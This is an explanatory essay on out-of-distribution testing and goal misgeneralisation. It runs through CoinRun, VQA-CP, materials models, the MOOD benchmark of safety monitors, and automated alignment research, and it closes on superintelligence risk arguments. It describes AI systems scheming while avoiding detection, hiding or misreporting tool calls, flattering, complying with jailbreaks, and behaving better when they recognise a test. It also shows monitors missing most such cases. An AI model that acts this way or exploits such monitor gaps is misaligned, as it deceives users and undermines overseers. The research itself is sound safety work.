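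Nobody would accept that rule, but choosing among reasonable rules can have much the same effect. Suppose there are 20 sensible ways to score the agent, and a good agent has a 5% chance of falling short on each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 64% chance of falling short on at least one. The retailer can exploit the choice of rule too, since a poor agent with a 70% chance of falling short on each will almost certainly pass at least one. The critic and the retailer therefore need a *failure standard*, a rule fixed before the test that defines which behavior counts as failure.

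### Losing an ability and using it for something else

Suppose they agree on a standard, and the agent breaks the shop's rules on a fifth of the requests. It may have misread the Portuguese and opened the wrong orders, which is a loss of ability. Or it may have understood every message but tried to please the customer instead of following the rules. If customers in training were nearly always happy with the decisions the rules required, training rewarded both goals equally. When a customer in the new shop objects to a correct refusal, the agent might then open the right order, cite an exception that doesn't apply, and pay. This would be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

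Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition. They ask whether a system's behavior looks more like the pursuit of some goal or more like a fixed set of reactions, which they call a *device*. Let $\tau$ be a *trajectory*, the record of what the system saw and did. They compare

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

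where $R$ ranges over possible reward functions, $d$ ranges over devices, and each $\eta$ gives their prior probabilities. A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, it was 0.07. But paths that led to the goal wherever it stood also scored 0.9999. The formula can therefore be used to detect that a system is pursuing a goal, but the reward function is needed to determine whether it is the right one. Langosco and colleagues concede that the definition is hard to use in practice, because a sensible prior over goals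 is difficult to write down and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

Rohin Shah and his co-authors, who proposed the term, gave a broader account in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which also covers systems that don't learn by reinforcement. They require that the system be able to reach the intended goal in the new environment, so an agent that fails because it cannot read Portuguese doesn't qualify. A companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, mentions the language model Gopher, which learned a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked the user redundant questions. The researchers designed the task to test whether a system that must gather information to solve a problem would go on gathering it for its own sake.

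The two kinds of failure need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of what its actions lead to and another of which results are good. Improving the first model should help if the agent acts incompetently, but it can make matters worse if the second model is biased, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently. A retailer who knew only that the agent broke the rules on a fifth of requests might pay to improve its Portuguese and get an agent that invents exceptions more fluently.

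### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

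For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers distinguished this from an ordinary loss of ability, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agents saw.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. This was only slightly better than a crude program that just moves right, sometimes jumping, which got the coin 55.50% of the time by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

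Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomising just 2% of them, or about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more reduced it further. The effect of the 2% is striking because it changes the training reward so little. If an agent that goes right still hits 59% of randomly placed coins, it misses the coin in only about 0.8% of the levels in such a training set. However, the training distribution then included levels like those in the test, so the test no longer showed how the agent handles a kind of level it had never encountered.

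In these runs, they counted a failure of ability when an agent died or got stuck, and a failure of goal when it reached the end of the level without getting the coin. They measured the first on levels like those in training and the second on the test levels, so the two rates don't describe the same runs. They also estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this, which suggests that seeing the coin affected their behavior at least slightly.

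"Go right" is a guess about what the agents had learned, since they might instead have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. The part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right. Another part, the *critic*, estimates future reward during training, and its estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Even this small system may therefore have no single goal, although one can still predict what it will do when the wall opens.

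### What makes reaching the coin the goal

"Reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the training record which was the goal. Similarly, the answers in the no-free-lunch example were compatible with every answer to the unseen requests. Going right is a failure only if something outside the training record makes it one.

One possible standard for failure is what the designer intended beforehand. Langosco and colleagues plainly meant the agent to get the coin. But another of their experiments shows that designers may have no relevant intention. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. They say that this is goal misgeneralisation *if* the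 agent was supposed to collect lines. A designer who had only thought about yellow lines could not say whether it was. They could decide after the test, but they would then be choosing the standard knowing the result.

With a written specification, we don't have to guess at intentions. CoinRun's specification is its reward code, which rewards the agent if and only if it collects the coin, wherever the coin is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore treats the goal as correctly specified. A retailer's written rules may not capture what the retailer wants so well. Suppose they require a refund for any parcel that the courier's system lists as undelivered after 30 days. In the new shop, that system breaks down and lists every parcel as undelivered, so the agent refunds every order. The agent has followed the specification perfectly, but the retailer will still say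 that something went badly wrong.

Researchers would call this *goal misspecification*: the stated objective doesn't capture what people wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a system can have both problems at once, learning the wrong goal from an objective that was already wrong. The retailer could judge the agent by the specification and blame the rule, or judge the agent by what the retailer wanted and blame the agent. A critic who predicts "failure" without choosing between these standards leaves open whether the rule or the agent is at fault.

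Having informed people judge each case doesn't always settle whether a system has failed. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses a real example. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's ratings of its answers, but it would still give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded such answers. Shah and his co-authors asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have scored the advice highly and others would have scored it low.

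Shah and his co-authors suggest asking how the raters would have reacted if InstructGPT had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, InstructGPT misgeneralised its goal. Otherwise, it did what its training rewarded. But raters who disagree about the advice will probably disagree about the refusal too. Shah and his co-authors expect such questions to become harder to answer as systems grow more complicated. A majority vote would produce a verdict, but somebody would have to choose the voters and the voting rule before the test.

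None of these candidates works everywhere, but a claim about one test needs only a stipulated standard of failure, such as "the agent fails if it reaches the end of the level without the coin". It doesn't need a theory of what goals really are. Intentions, specifications and judgements are all reasons for choosing one standard over another. People who think the standard has nothing to do with what they care about can say so before the test.

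Sometimes very little information is enough to settle what counts as failure. After the rerun described above, Armstrong and colleagues let their proprietary algorithm, ACE, explore 50 of the altered levels without any reward. ACE compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After further training on the altered levels with its own estimate of that reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. Another version, which pursued the average of the two goals with no human choice, got it 65.42% of the time.

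The person supplied one bit of information that was missing from the original training. Ten such bits could in principle pick one goal out of about a thousand. But this assumes that the intended goal is among them and that the person can recognise it from a picture. A coin is easy to tell from a wall, but "follow the shop's rules" is much harder to tell from "please the customer" if the pictures for both goals show a contented customer receiving money.

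### When to compare the agent with a person

People also act badly in strange enough situations. A clerk who can't read Portuguese would mishandle most of the 500 requests, and a clerk working during a fire would probably mishandle all of them. If the agent does no worse, the critic may seem to be holding it to a standard nobody meets.

Which person to compare the agent with depends on what one wants to decide. If the retailer would otherwise hire a bilingual clerk in Brazil, that clerk's record is the relevant one, even though the clerk has read Portuguese since childhood and the agent was trained on no Portuguese refund requests. Someone who wants to know whether the agent *generalises* worse than people do needs a clerk to whom the Brazilian shop is about as unfamiliar as it is to the agent. Confusing these comparisons makes it easy to excuse an agent that the retailer shouldn't use, or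 to fault one for lacking experience that the clerk has.

If the retailer is choosing between two agents, it should compare them with each other. Comparing an agent with a person may not help to show which goal the agent has learned. In CoinRun, only a comparison with a program that ignores the coin showed how little a success rate of 59% meant. Armstrong and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares the agent with the policy that would earn the most *intended* reward in the new environment. This sensibly excludes hopeless environments, such as the shop whose payment system has permanently broken down.

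If a person succeeds in an unfamiliar environment, that shows success there is possible, which strengthens a complaint against an agent that fails. The agent isn't fully excused if people fail too, because the harm may be unacceptable whoever causes it. For example, if neither human operators nor an AI system can run a power grid safely in some emergency, the grid may need a manual cut-off.

Two systems with the same error rate can also carry different risks. Suppose a new kind of forgery has a 1% chance of fooling any one clerk, and there are 1,000 shops with a clerk in each. If the clerks err independently, the forgery will fool about 10 of them, and almost never more than 25. If the same agent works in all 1,000 shops and has a 1% chance of being vulnerable, the expected number is still 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. A retailer that can absorb 25 losses but not 1,000 should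 demand a much lower error rate from the agent than from its clerks.

Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. By that standard, people are a case of goal misgeneralisation. But an employer wouldn't count this as a failure in a clerk, because the process that shaped a system's behavior doesn't automatically supply the standard for judging it. The refund agent's training reward matters to the retailer because the retailer chose it to get something it wanted.

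### "Too confused to be dangerous"

The worst failures would require both bad behavior and working abilities. One might hope that a situation strange enough to break a system's good behavior would also leave it too confused to do much damage. The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* calls this the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture", which says that a system too far from its training distribution to be aligned won't act intelligently either.

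The person who posed the conjecture was rephrasing an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its error on the training data. Gradient descent can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a network that does harm intelligently must use parts that were active in training. The conjecture is stronger than this argument, because it holds that once a system is too far from training for its alignment to survive, its intelligence won't survive either.

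Christiano replied, "I definitely don't believe this!" He does think that whatever machinery works in a network must have been working on the training distribution, and that in some sense it does the same thing later. This gives him hope that researchers could catch dangerous failures in advance by studying a network's internals. But he doesn't think it follows that the machinery still aims at the same goal in a new environment, or at any goal related to the training objective.

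CoinRun supports him, at least against the general conjecture. Only the coin had moved in the test levels, and the pits and monsters looked as they had in training, so the agents dealt with them as well as before. The person who posed the conjecture had already suggested that a situation could be unfamiliar to a system as a whole but familiar to its parts. Similarly, if the Brazilian shop uses the same order database and payment tool as the English one, the refund agent may make terrible decisions about Portuguese requests and carry out those decisions without error.

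A counterexample doesn't show how often goal misgeneralization happens. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalls that several of their demonstrations took repeated adjustment. In one game the agent was supposed to collect shields, but at first it ran away from the monsters or moved almost at random. Other ideas never produced a clear result. A language model that summarised essays sometimes made up facts, but overall it seemed to be doing "weird stuff" rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. Two of their examples needed no such adjustment, but one of these was InstructGPT, whose classification was in doubt.

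In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, a commenter concluded that systems can keep surprising amounts of competence in odd circumstances but usually don't. The respondent agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but not of future ones, because they would be more general and more competent. The respondent added that language models in odd circumstances still looked competent in some ways but behaved too strangely for anyone to attribute a simple goal to them. Later models are far more capable, so the old failure rates are a poor guide to how often these models would stay competent while behaving badly.

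Another participant in the discussion of the conjecture argued that a system's alignment and its abilities rely on different abstractions, and nothing guarantees that the first will last as long as the second. This alone would allow either to fail first. But an agent that can notice its mistakes has a better chance of recovering its abilities. If it enters a wrong order number, the database returns an error and it can try again, whereas a payment to someone the rules exclude goes through without an error. This difference depends on the environment, and the retailer can reduce it by adding a check that blocks forbidden payments.

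Some participants hoped to make the conjecture unnecessary by shutting a system down whenever it left a familiar environment. One imagined a factory robot that opens an emergency exit while retrieving a dropped part. A program trained to compress ordinary factory scenes would compress the daylight outside badly, and this would trigger a controlled stop. Another participant replied that the dangerous change might look ordinary. If a new machine with its own AI arrived on the factory floor, the program could still compress the scene well, even though the robot had never worked alongside another AI and might pursue the wrong goal around one.

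## Tests built to be out-of-distribution and what they found

Once people have agreed on the environments and the failure standard, the simplest way to build the test is to keep some feature out of the training data and then test the system on cases that have it, as the retailer can do with orders above \$300. Researchers have built many benchmarks (shared sets of test cases) this way. Several of the older ones turned out to be easier than they looked, because a system could score well without the ability their designers wanted to measure.

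### A program that guesses the rarer answer

In visual question answering, a system looks at a picture and answers a question about it. The usual datasets let a system guess many of the answers without looking. For example, the answer to a question that begins "Is there a" is usually yes. The VQA-CP benchmark (for "changing priors") is meant to expose systems that guess. It sorts the questions of an older dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words, then divides them between training and test so that answers common for a type in training are rare for that type in the test.

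In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed that a high score on this benchmark could mean little. They wrote a program that does not use the picture. It finds the question's type, counts how often each answer to that type occurred in training, and picks an answer at random, favouring the rare ones. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right and 49% of the questions about numbers, while the best published methods in their comparison got 73% and 31%. On the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, it got 0.02%.

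Most of the published methods relied in some way on knowing how the designers had built the test, though not always on purpose. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose their settings, which could steer a method towards reversed answers.

The usual check on familiar data didn't reveal the problem either. Researchers retrained each method on VQA v2, where yes and no are about equally common, so reversing the guesses barely lowers accuracy. The random program's accuracy on yes/no questions there fell only from 66% to 64% when it favoured rare answers. On 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues set aside from VQA-CP's own training data, the same change lowered it from 70% to 55%.

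A tester need not keep the environment class secret, because the trouble came from using a single known reversal, which a developer could build into the system. Teney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of shift, and that researchers test the same trained model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A critic and a retailer could likewise agree to test the refund agent in shops with many mixes of right answers, and draw the particular shops after training ends. An agent that favoured rare answers would then do well in some shops and badly in others.

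### Shortcuts that still work in the test

VQA-CP at least changed the pattern that systems were exploiting, which many benchmarks for *domain generalisation* (the ability to work with data from new places or sources) don't do. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced its own image benchmark, points out that the common ones do not deliberately link the environment to the right answer. In one of them, WILDS-FMOW, the mix of labels differs between African and non-African regions, but the test images come from later years and don't reverse that pattern.

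Suppose that in the retailer's training data, whether a customer names the courier predicts the right decision 90% of the time. An agent that relies on this cue alone is right 90% of the time on that data, while an agent that reads the facts of each case is right 85% of the time in any shop. In a new shop where the cue is right 88% of the time, the first agent still scores higher, 88% to 85%. In a shop where the cue is right only 10% of the time, the first agent scores 10% and the second 85%. A benchmark made of shops like the first new one is misspecified for finding out which agent relies on a shortcut, however unfamiliar the customers are, because it gives that agent the higher score.

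*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a test that reversed an extreme artificial correlation in the clinical training data. A model trained in the ordinary way relied completely on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the test. Methods designed for new domains did better, but they were still well below a model trained without the artificial correlation, and they had a significant advantage only when the correlation was extreme. A reversed test is therefore good at revealing a shortcut, but the size of the drop doesn't indicate how badly the system would do under a milder change.

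### New elements, familiar materials

A test can also fail to be out-of-distribution because the feature its designers removed made little difference. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict a compound's formation energy, the energy it gains or loses when it forms from its elements. They left one group of materials out of training, such as everything containing magnesium or every cubic crystal, and tested the models on that group. They ran more than 700 of these tests, using three databases and six ways of grouping materials.

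The models passed most of these tests. The usual measure of success, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On one large database, a neural network that represents crystals as graphs scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out a single element. Even a much simpler method, boosted decision trees, did so in 68%. The failures mostly involved nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

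Li and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two senses of OOD. A test set is *statistically* OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, and *representationally* OOD if its materials also lie outside the region that the training materials occupy when described in detail. All 700 tests were statistically OOD, but most were not representationally OOD. For example, slightly distorting a cubic crystal makes it non-cubic, so a training set with every cubic crystal removed still contains many near-copies of them.

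They drew two-dimensional maps on which similar materials lie close together, and counted a test material as representationally OOD if it fell outside the regions dense with training materials. When the model was trained on simpler materials and tested on those with five or more elements, 92% of the test materials lay inside the training region. Other researchers had presented success on this test as a new ability of large models. When the training set contained no oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside the training region. The model's $R^2$ was close to 0 for those and above 0.9 for the rest.

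This explanation could become circular. If the map comes from the model under test, materials may look familiar because the model handles them well, and then no result could count against the claim that models fail out of distribution. Li and colleagues partly avoid this by drawing some maps from chemical and structural measurements that don't depend on what the model learned. On one of these, 93% of the materials containing an element from the fifth row of the periodic table lay inside the training region, although the training set had no such elements. Both kinds of map still compress many dimensions into two, and Balestriero and colleagues warned that this can make interpolation look more common than it is.

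The effect of more training data also depended on this distinction. More data steadily reduced the error on test materials inside the training region, but for hydrogen compounds, raising the number of training materials from 10,000 to a million made the error about five times larger. A developer who tested only on materials inside the training region would have concluded that more data was the solution.

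Whether even the bad results count as failures depends on the standard. The graph network consistently overestimated the formation energies of oxygen compounds, so its $R^2$ was poor, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. They might satisfy a chemist who wants to know which compounds to try first, though one who needs exact energies would say the network failed.

### Seven failures left out of training

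*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests *monitors*, programs that read an AI assistant's conversations and flag unsafe behavior. Existing monitors were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure the data doesn't cover. Even if researchers found such failures, developers would probably add them to the training data for the next generation, and the benchmark would soon be out of date. Outsiders also can't remove anything from a commercial language model's training data, so Feng, Srivastava and colleagues train the monitors they test.

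Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), therefore comes with a restricted training set, which contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and a larger collection of ordinary instruction-following examples. They tried to exclude seven kinds of failure from both. In four, the whole conversation is unlike the training data, as when the assistant has software tools and misuses them. In the other three (scheming, flattery and controlling the user), the user's message comes from the same source as in training and only the assistant's reply is unusual.

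Each monitor gives a conversation a score, and Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flags only 1% of familiar, safe conversations. A monitor built on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. The table shows its results for the held-out kinds, along with the share of the monitor's training conversations that appeared to contain the same failure.

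| Held-out failure | Unsafe conversations caught | Apparent matches in training |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the user into self-damaging acts in order to control them | 82.7% | 7.8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 0.3% |
| Complying with a disguised harmful request (a *jailbreak*) | 46.3% | 2.9% |
| Scheming against the user while trying to avoid detection | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Hiding a tool call from the user | 2.8% | 0.7% |
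| Misrepresenting missing tools or failed tool calls | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The monitor's average recall (the share of unsafe conversations it caught) was 38.8%. Adding a detector for unusual activity inside the monitor raised this to 44.8%, and adding a second detector, for improbable text, raised it to 45.7%. These averages include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation; for the seven held-out kinds alone, the averages were 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, respectively.

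Even these averages combine very different results. "The monitor fails out of distribution" is a fair description of its results on insecure code but not of its results on controlling replies.

### Looking for leaks

A held-out property is useful only if it is absent from training. Feng and colleagues checked this with a *leakage audit*. They wrote a description of each property, such as "the assistant uses exceedingly flattering and pandering language", and had a language model judge whether conversations sampled from the training and test sets matched it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched, compared with mostly a few per cent or less of the training conversations, and at most 7.8%. They attributed most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge.

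They are probably right, but even a small share of examples in training can matter. If the 7.8% is representative, about 6,600 of the monitor's training conversations are apparent matches. Even if only one in ten of those were genuine, the monitor would have been trained on more than 600 examples of a failure that is supposed to be new to it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. The failure with the most apparent matches in training is also the one the monitor caught most often, though that could be a coincidence, since flattery had the fewest matches and the monitor still caught half of it.

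An audit like this can find only the conversations its description covers. A judge looking for flattery will miss training conversations in which the assistant insults the user, though these might also teach a monitor that an assistant's tone can be unsafe. Feng and colleagues checked whether the held-out conversations differed from the training ones in obvious ways, and found that their lengths and reading levels overlapped, so a monitor couldn't pick them out by such features alone.

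### What the underlying model had already read

The monitors started from language models trained on a large part of the web, presumably including plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues accept that some of their held-out failures are not new relative to this earlier training. They argue that it can be ignored because a monitor learns which behaviors are harmful from its later training. They add that monitors that had already learned to treat these failures as unsafe should not have missed as many as these did.

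This defence works better for the monitor's failures than for its successes. A monitor that misses all the insecure code has failed to generalise from its safety training, even with the help of the underlying model's pretraining. One that catches 83% of controlling replies might do so because of pretraining, leakage or real generalisation, and the benchmark has no way to separate these explanations.

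Researchers can remove the uncertainty by training a model from scratch. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* trained models on operations on strings of letters to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The hypothesis was that these steps imitate reasoning from the training data, so they should become less reliable as a question departs further from that data. The researchers varied the task, length and format separately, and found that the reasoning was brittle beyond the training distribution.

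These results may not carry over to commercial models. Training a model on only a few operations on letters does little to make it learn a general way of combining steps, while commercial models are trained on an enormous variety of problems. The experiments can refute the claim that written-out reasoning always extends to new tasks, but they can't show how often a large model's reasoning will fail in real use.

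Size and broad pretraining don't guarantee generalisation. In MOOD, a monitor built on the largest of three Qwen2.5 models had an average recall of 36%, compared with 29% for the smallest. But Feng and colleagues built monitors on six models in all, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each caught 0.0% of the insecure code. Someone who dismisses a result as an artefact of small models should therefore explain what about larger models would change it.

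### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar to the monitors. The monitor alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when combined with the detector for unusual internal activity.

Both versions had a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations, so that rate did not reveal the difference between them. If a tenth of a company's safe conversations were in Swahili, the version with the detector would flag about 10.7% of all safe conversations. Feng and colleagues found an easy remedy for this case. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left the average recall at 44.8%. A developer would have to repeat this for every other harmless kind of new conversation, after someone had noticed it and checked that it was harmless.

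Without the Swahili set, a monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar would have got a perfect score on the held-out failures. The retailer's test needs a similar control, because if every Portuguese request in it is a forgery, an agent that refuses all Portuguese customers will look excellent.

### Hiding a benchmark from automated researchers

A test of whether a *repair* generalises also needs something held out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. An agent could raise those scores without improving the model's behavior in any other way, so Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden, which they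 chose by two rules.

One rule requires the hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. For example, a model may state a falsehood because a user is pressing it to, or because it was instructed to lie. Both are deception, but a repair for one may not work for the other, and that wouldn't show that the repair fails to generalise. The other rule requires the hidden benchmark to have a different distribution, so that a model can't pass by memorising the kinds of cases it trained on. For power-seeking, the hidden benchmark used text games that the agents hadn't worked with. For hallucination, it used a different dataset. For prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads), the visible benchmarks used simple text tasks, and the hidden one used an agent with tools.

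Together, these rules make a failure easier to interpret. Suppose the retailer trains the agent to resist customers who plead for refunds that its policy forbids, and the agent then gives in to customers who plead in Portuguese. The mechanism is the same and the situation is new, so the training didn't generalise. If the agent instead accepts a forged receipt, the training may still have worked, because forgery is a different mechanism. Somebody has to decide which cases share a mechanism, and should do so before the test, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any failure by saying that it involved a different one.

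The best-ranked method for each kind of bad behavior beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also used the hidden scores to choose which methods to examine further. They acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmarks a validation set for that choice, so they tested the chosen methods again in conversations improvised by another AI system. Researchers who tuned their systems on VQA-CP's test set had not run a second test of this kind.

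The agents' proposals also showed why a hidden benchmark is necessary. Among the 1,601 methods they proposed, a monitoring system found ten that involved training data made to imitate a benchmark's format, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. A repair that worked only in one format would probably have scored well on the visible benchmark and done little elsewhere.

### How well one result predicts another

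Models' ranking on familiar cases doesn't reliably predict their ranking on unfamiliar ones. In the materials study, the ranking on familiar materials closely matched the ranking on new crystal structures. But a random forest, a simple method that was among the weakest on familiar materials, came first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest elements.

Training on more kinds of failure doesn't reliably help with a new kind either. Feng and colleagues trained one monitor on six of their seven held-out failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with a group of six monitors, each trained on one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any monitor in the group flagged it. When the seventh failure was scheming, the single monitor caught 82% of the conversations and the group caught 58%. When it was jailbreaks, the single monitor caught 61% and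 the group caught 69%. Training on varied failures apparently helped the monitor generalize to scheming but not to jailbreaks.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to predict such side effects systematically. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience, then strengthened one at a time in three language models and measured how much the other 23 changed. One method was to train the model on 50 answers that displayed the trait. Another language model scored all the results. Training for a harmless trait sometimes strengthened a worrying one. For example, models that learned to cooperate became more willing to help with harmful requests.

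They then compared ways of forecasting these changes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. Training the other two models the same way gave the best forecast, with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to display the trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the test questions but not the results, reached about 0.35.

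Part of this success did not depend on the particular trait, since a forecast that used only the average change from training on other traits also reached 0.58. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its state before assistant training, whichever trait the researchers chose. A retailer who trains a model on refunds might see a similar drift, which would be a reason to repeat the safety tests after any further training, as Hunter and colleagues recommend.

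Hunter and colleagues call these side effects out-of-distribution generalisation, but by new situations they mean questions about traits other than the one they trained. They acknowledge that some of the traits are intrinsically related, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so their measure mixes generalisation to new situations with effects one would expect anyway. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The 0.71 suggests that a similar model with the same training is a better guide than an AI system's opinion. It doesn't indicate how well the refund agent's record in English predicts its record in Portuguese.

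### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. Feng and colleagues note that recent models have become more likely to mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Even if the messages in a test are copies of real ones, other features may reveal the test, such as an empty order history, a customer who replies instantly, or a payment system that never moves money. The test is then a distribution shift that the model may respond to.

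Suppose the refund agent recognises a share $r$ of test cases as tests. It fails in a fraction $f_1$ of the cases that it takes for tests and a fraction $f_0$ of the rest. The failure rate in the test is $rf_1+(1-r)f_0$. In the real shop, the agent takes a share $s$ of ordinary requests for tests. If the two sets of requests are otherwise alike, the real failure rate exceeds the measured one by

$$(r-s)(f_0-f_1).$$

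The agent might recognise 60% of test cases and mistake 5% of real ones for tests. If it fails in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 6% of the rest, its failure rate is 3% in the test but 5.75% in the shop. If it recognised every test case, the measured rate would be 1%, and adding more cases of the same kind would not reveal the 6% rate. The retailer had the same problem when it tried to estimate the error rate on Portuguese requests from English ones.

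The formula also shows that how misleading a test is depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, as well as on how often it recognises one. A model that recognises 80% of tests but behaves the same way regardless causes no error, while one that recognises 20% may cause a large error if it behaves very differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

Comparing the recognised cases in a test with the others won't give a reliable estimate of this difference, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, crude scenarios may be easier both to recognise and to handle. A better experiment would use the same scenarios and randomly add or remove a feature that gives the test away, such as the empty order history. If the agent fails equally often with and without that feature, it probably isn't distorting the results, though another feature might be.

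It is also hard to know when a model has recognised a test. Counting how often its output mentions being tested misses any recognition that it doesn't write down. If developers trained a model not to mention tests, the count would fall even if the model recognised them as often as before.

Training meant to fix a failure can have a similar problem, because it could improve a model's scores by making the model better at spotting tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues reject any method that increases evaluation awareness. They also propose research on building tests that are hard for a model to recognise.

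A critic can use evaluation awareness to dismiss any good result, by saying that the agent passed only because it knew it was being tested. To make this objection testable, the critic should say which feature revealed the test and how much worse the agent would do without it. The retailer can then remove that feature and run the test again. The retailer can also have a clerk check a random sample of the agent's real decisions afterwards. If it always keeps the same records, the agent has nothing unusual to notice at the time.

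## Whether arguments about undescribed future environments mean anything

A clerk can check the refund agent's real decisions afterwards because a wrong refund costs the retailer little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody would be left to check the decisions of a sufficiently powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they predict that if anyone builds a *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the theory behind this prediction is unfalsifiable.

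Both sides have a stake in the answer. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of this danger for years, and Soares is its president. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.

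### An argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares develop their argument through stories and analogies, both in the book and on its companion website. We can reconstruct it as four premises:

1. Many different motives would make an AI behave well in training.
2. An AI that could overpower humanity would be in a situation unlike training, and the difference would affect what its motives led it to do.
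3. Most of the motives that fit the training would have disastrous results in that situation.
4. Nobody can test an AI in that situation beforehand.

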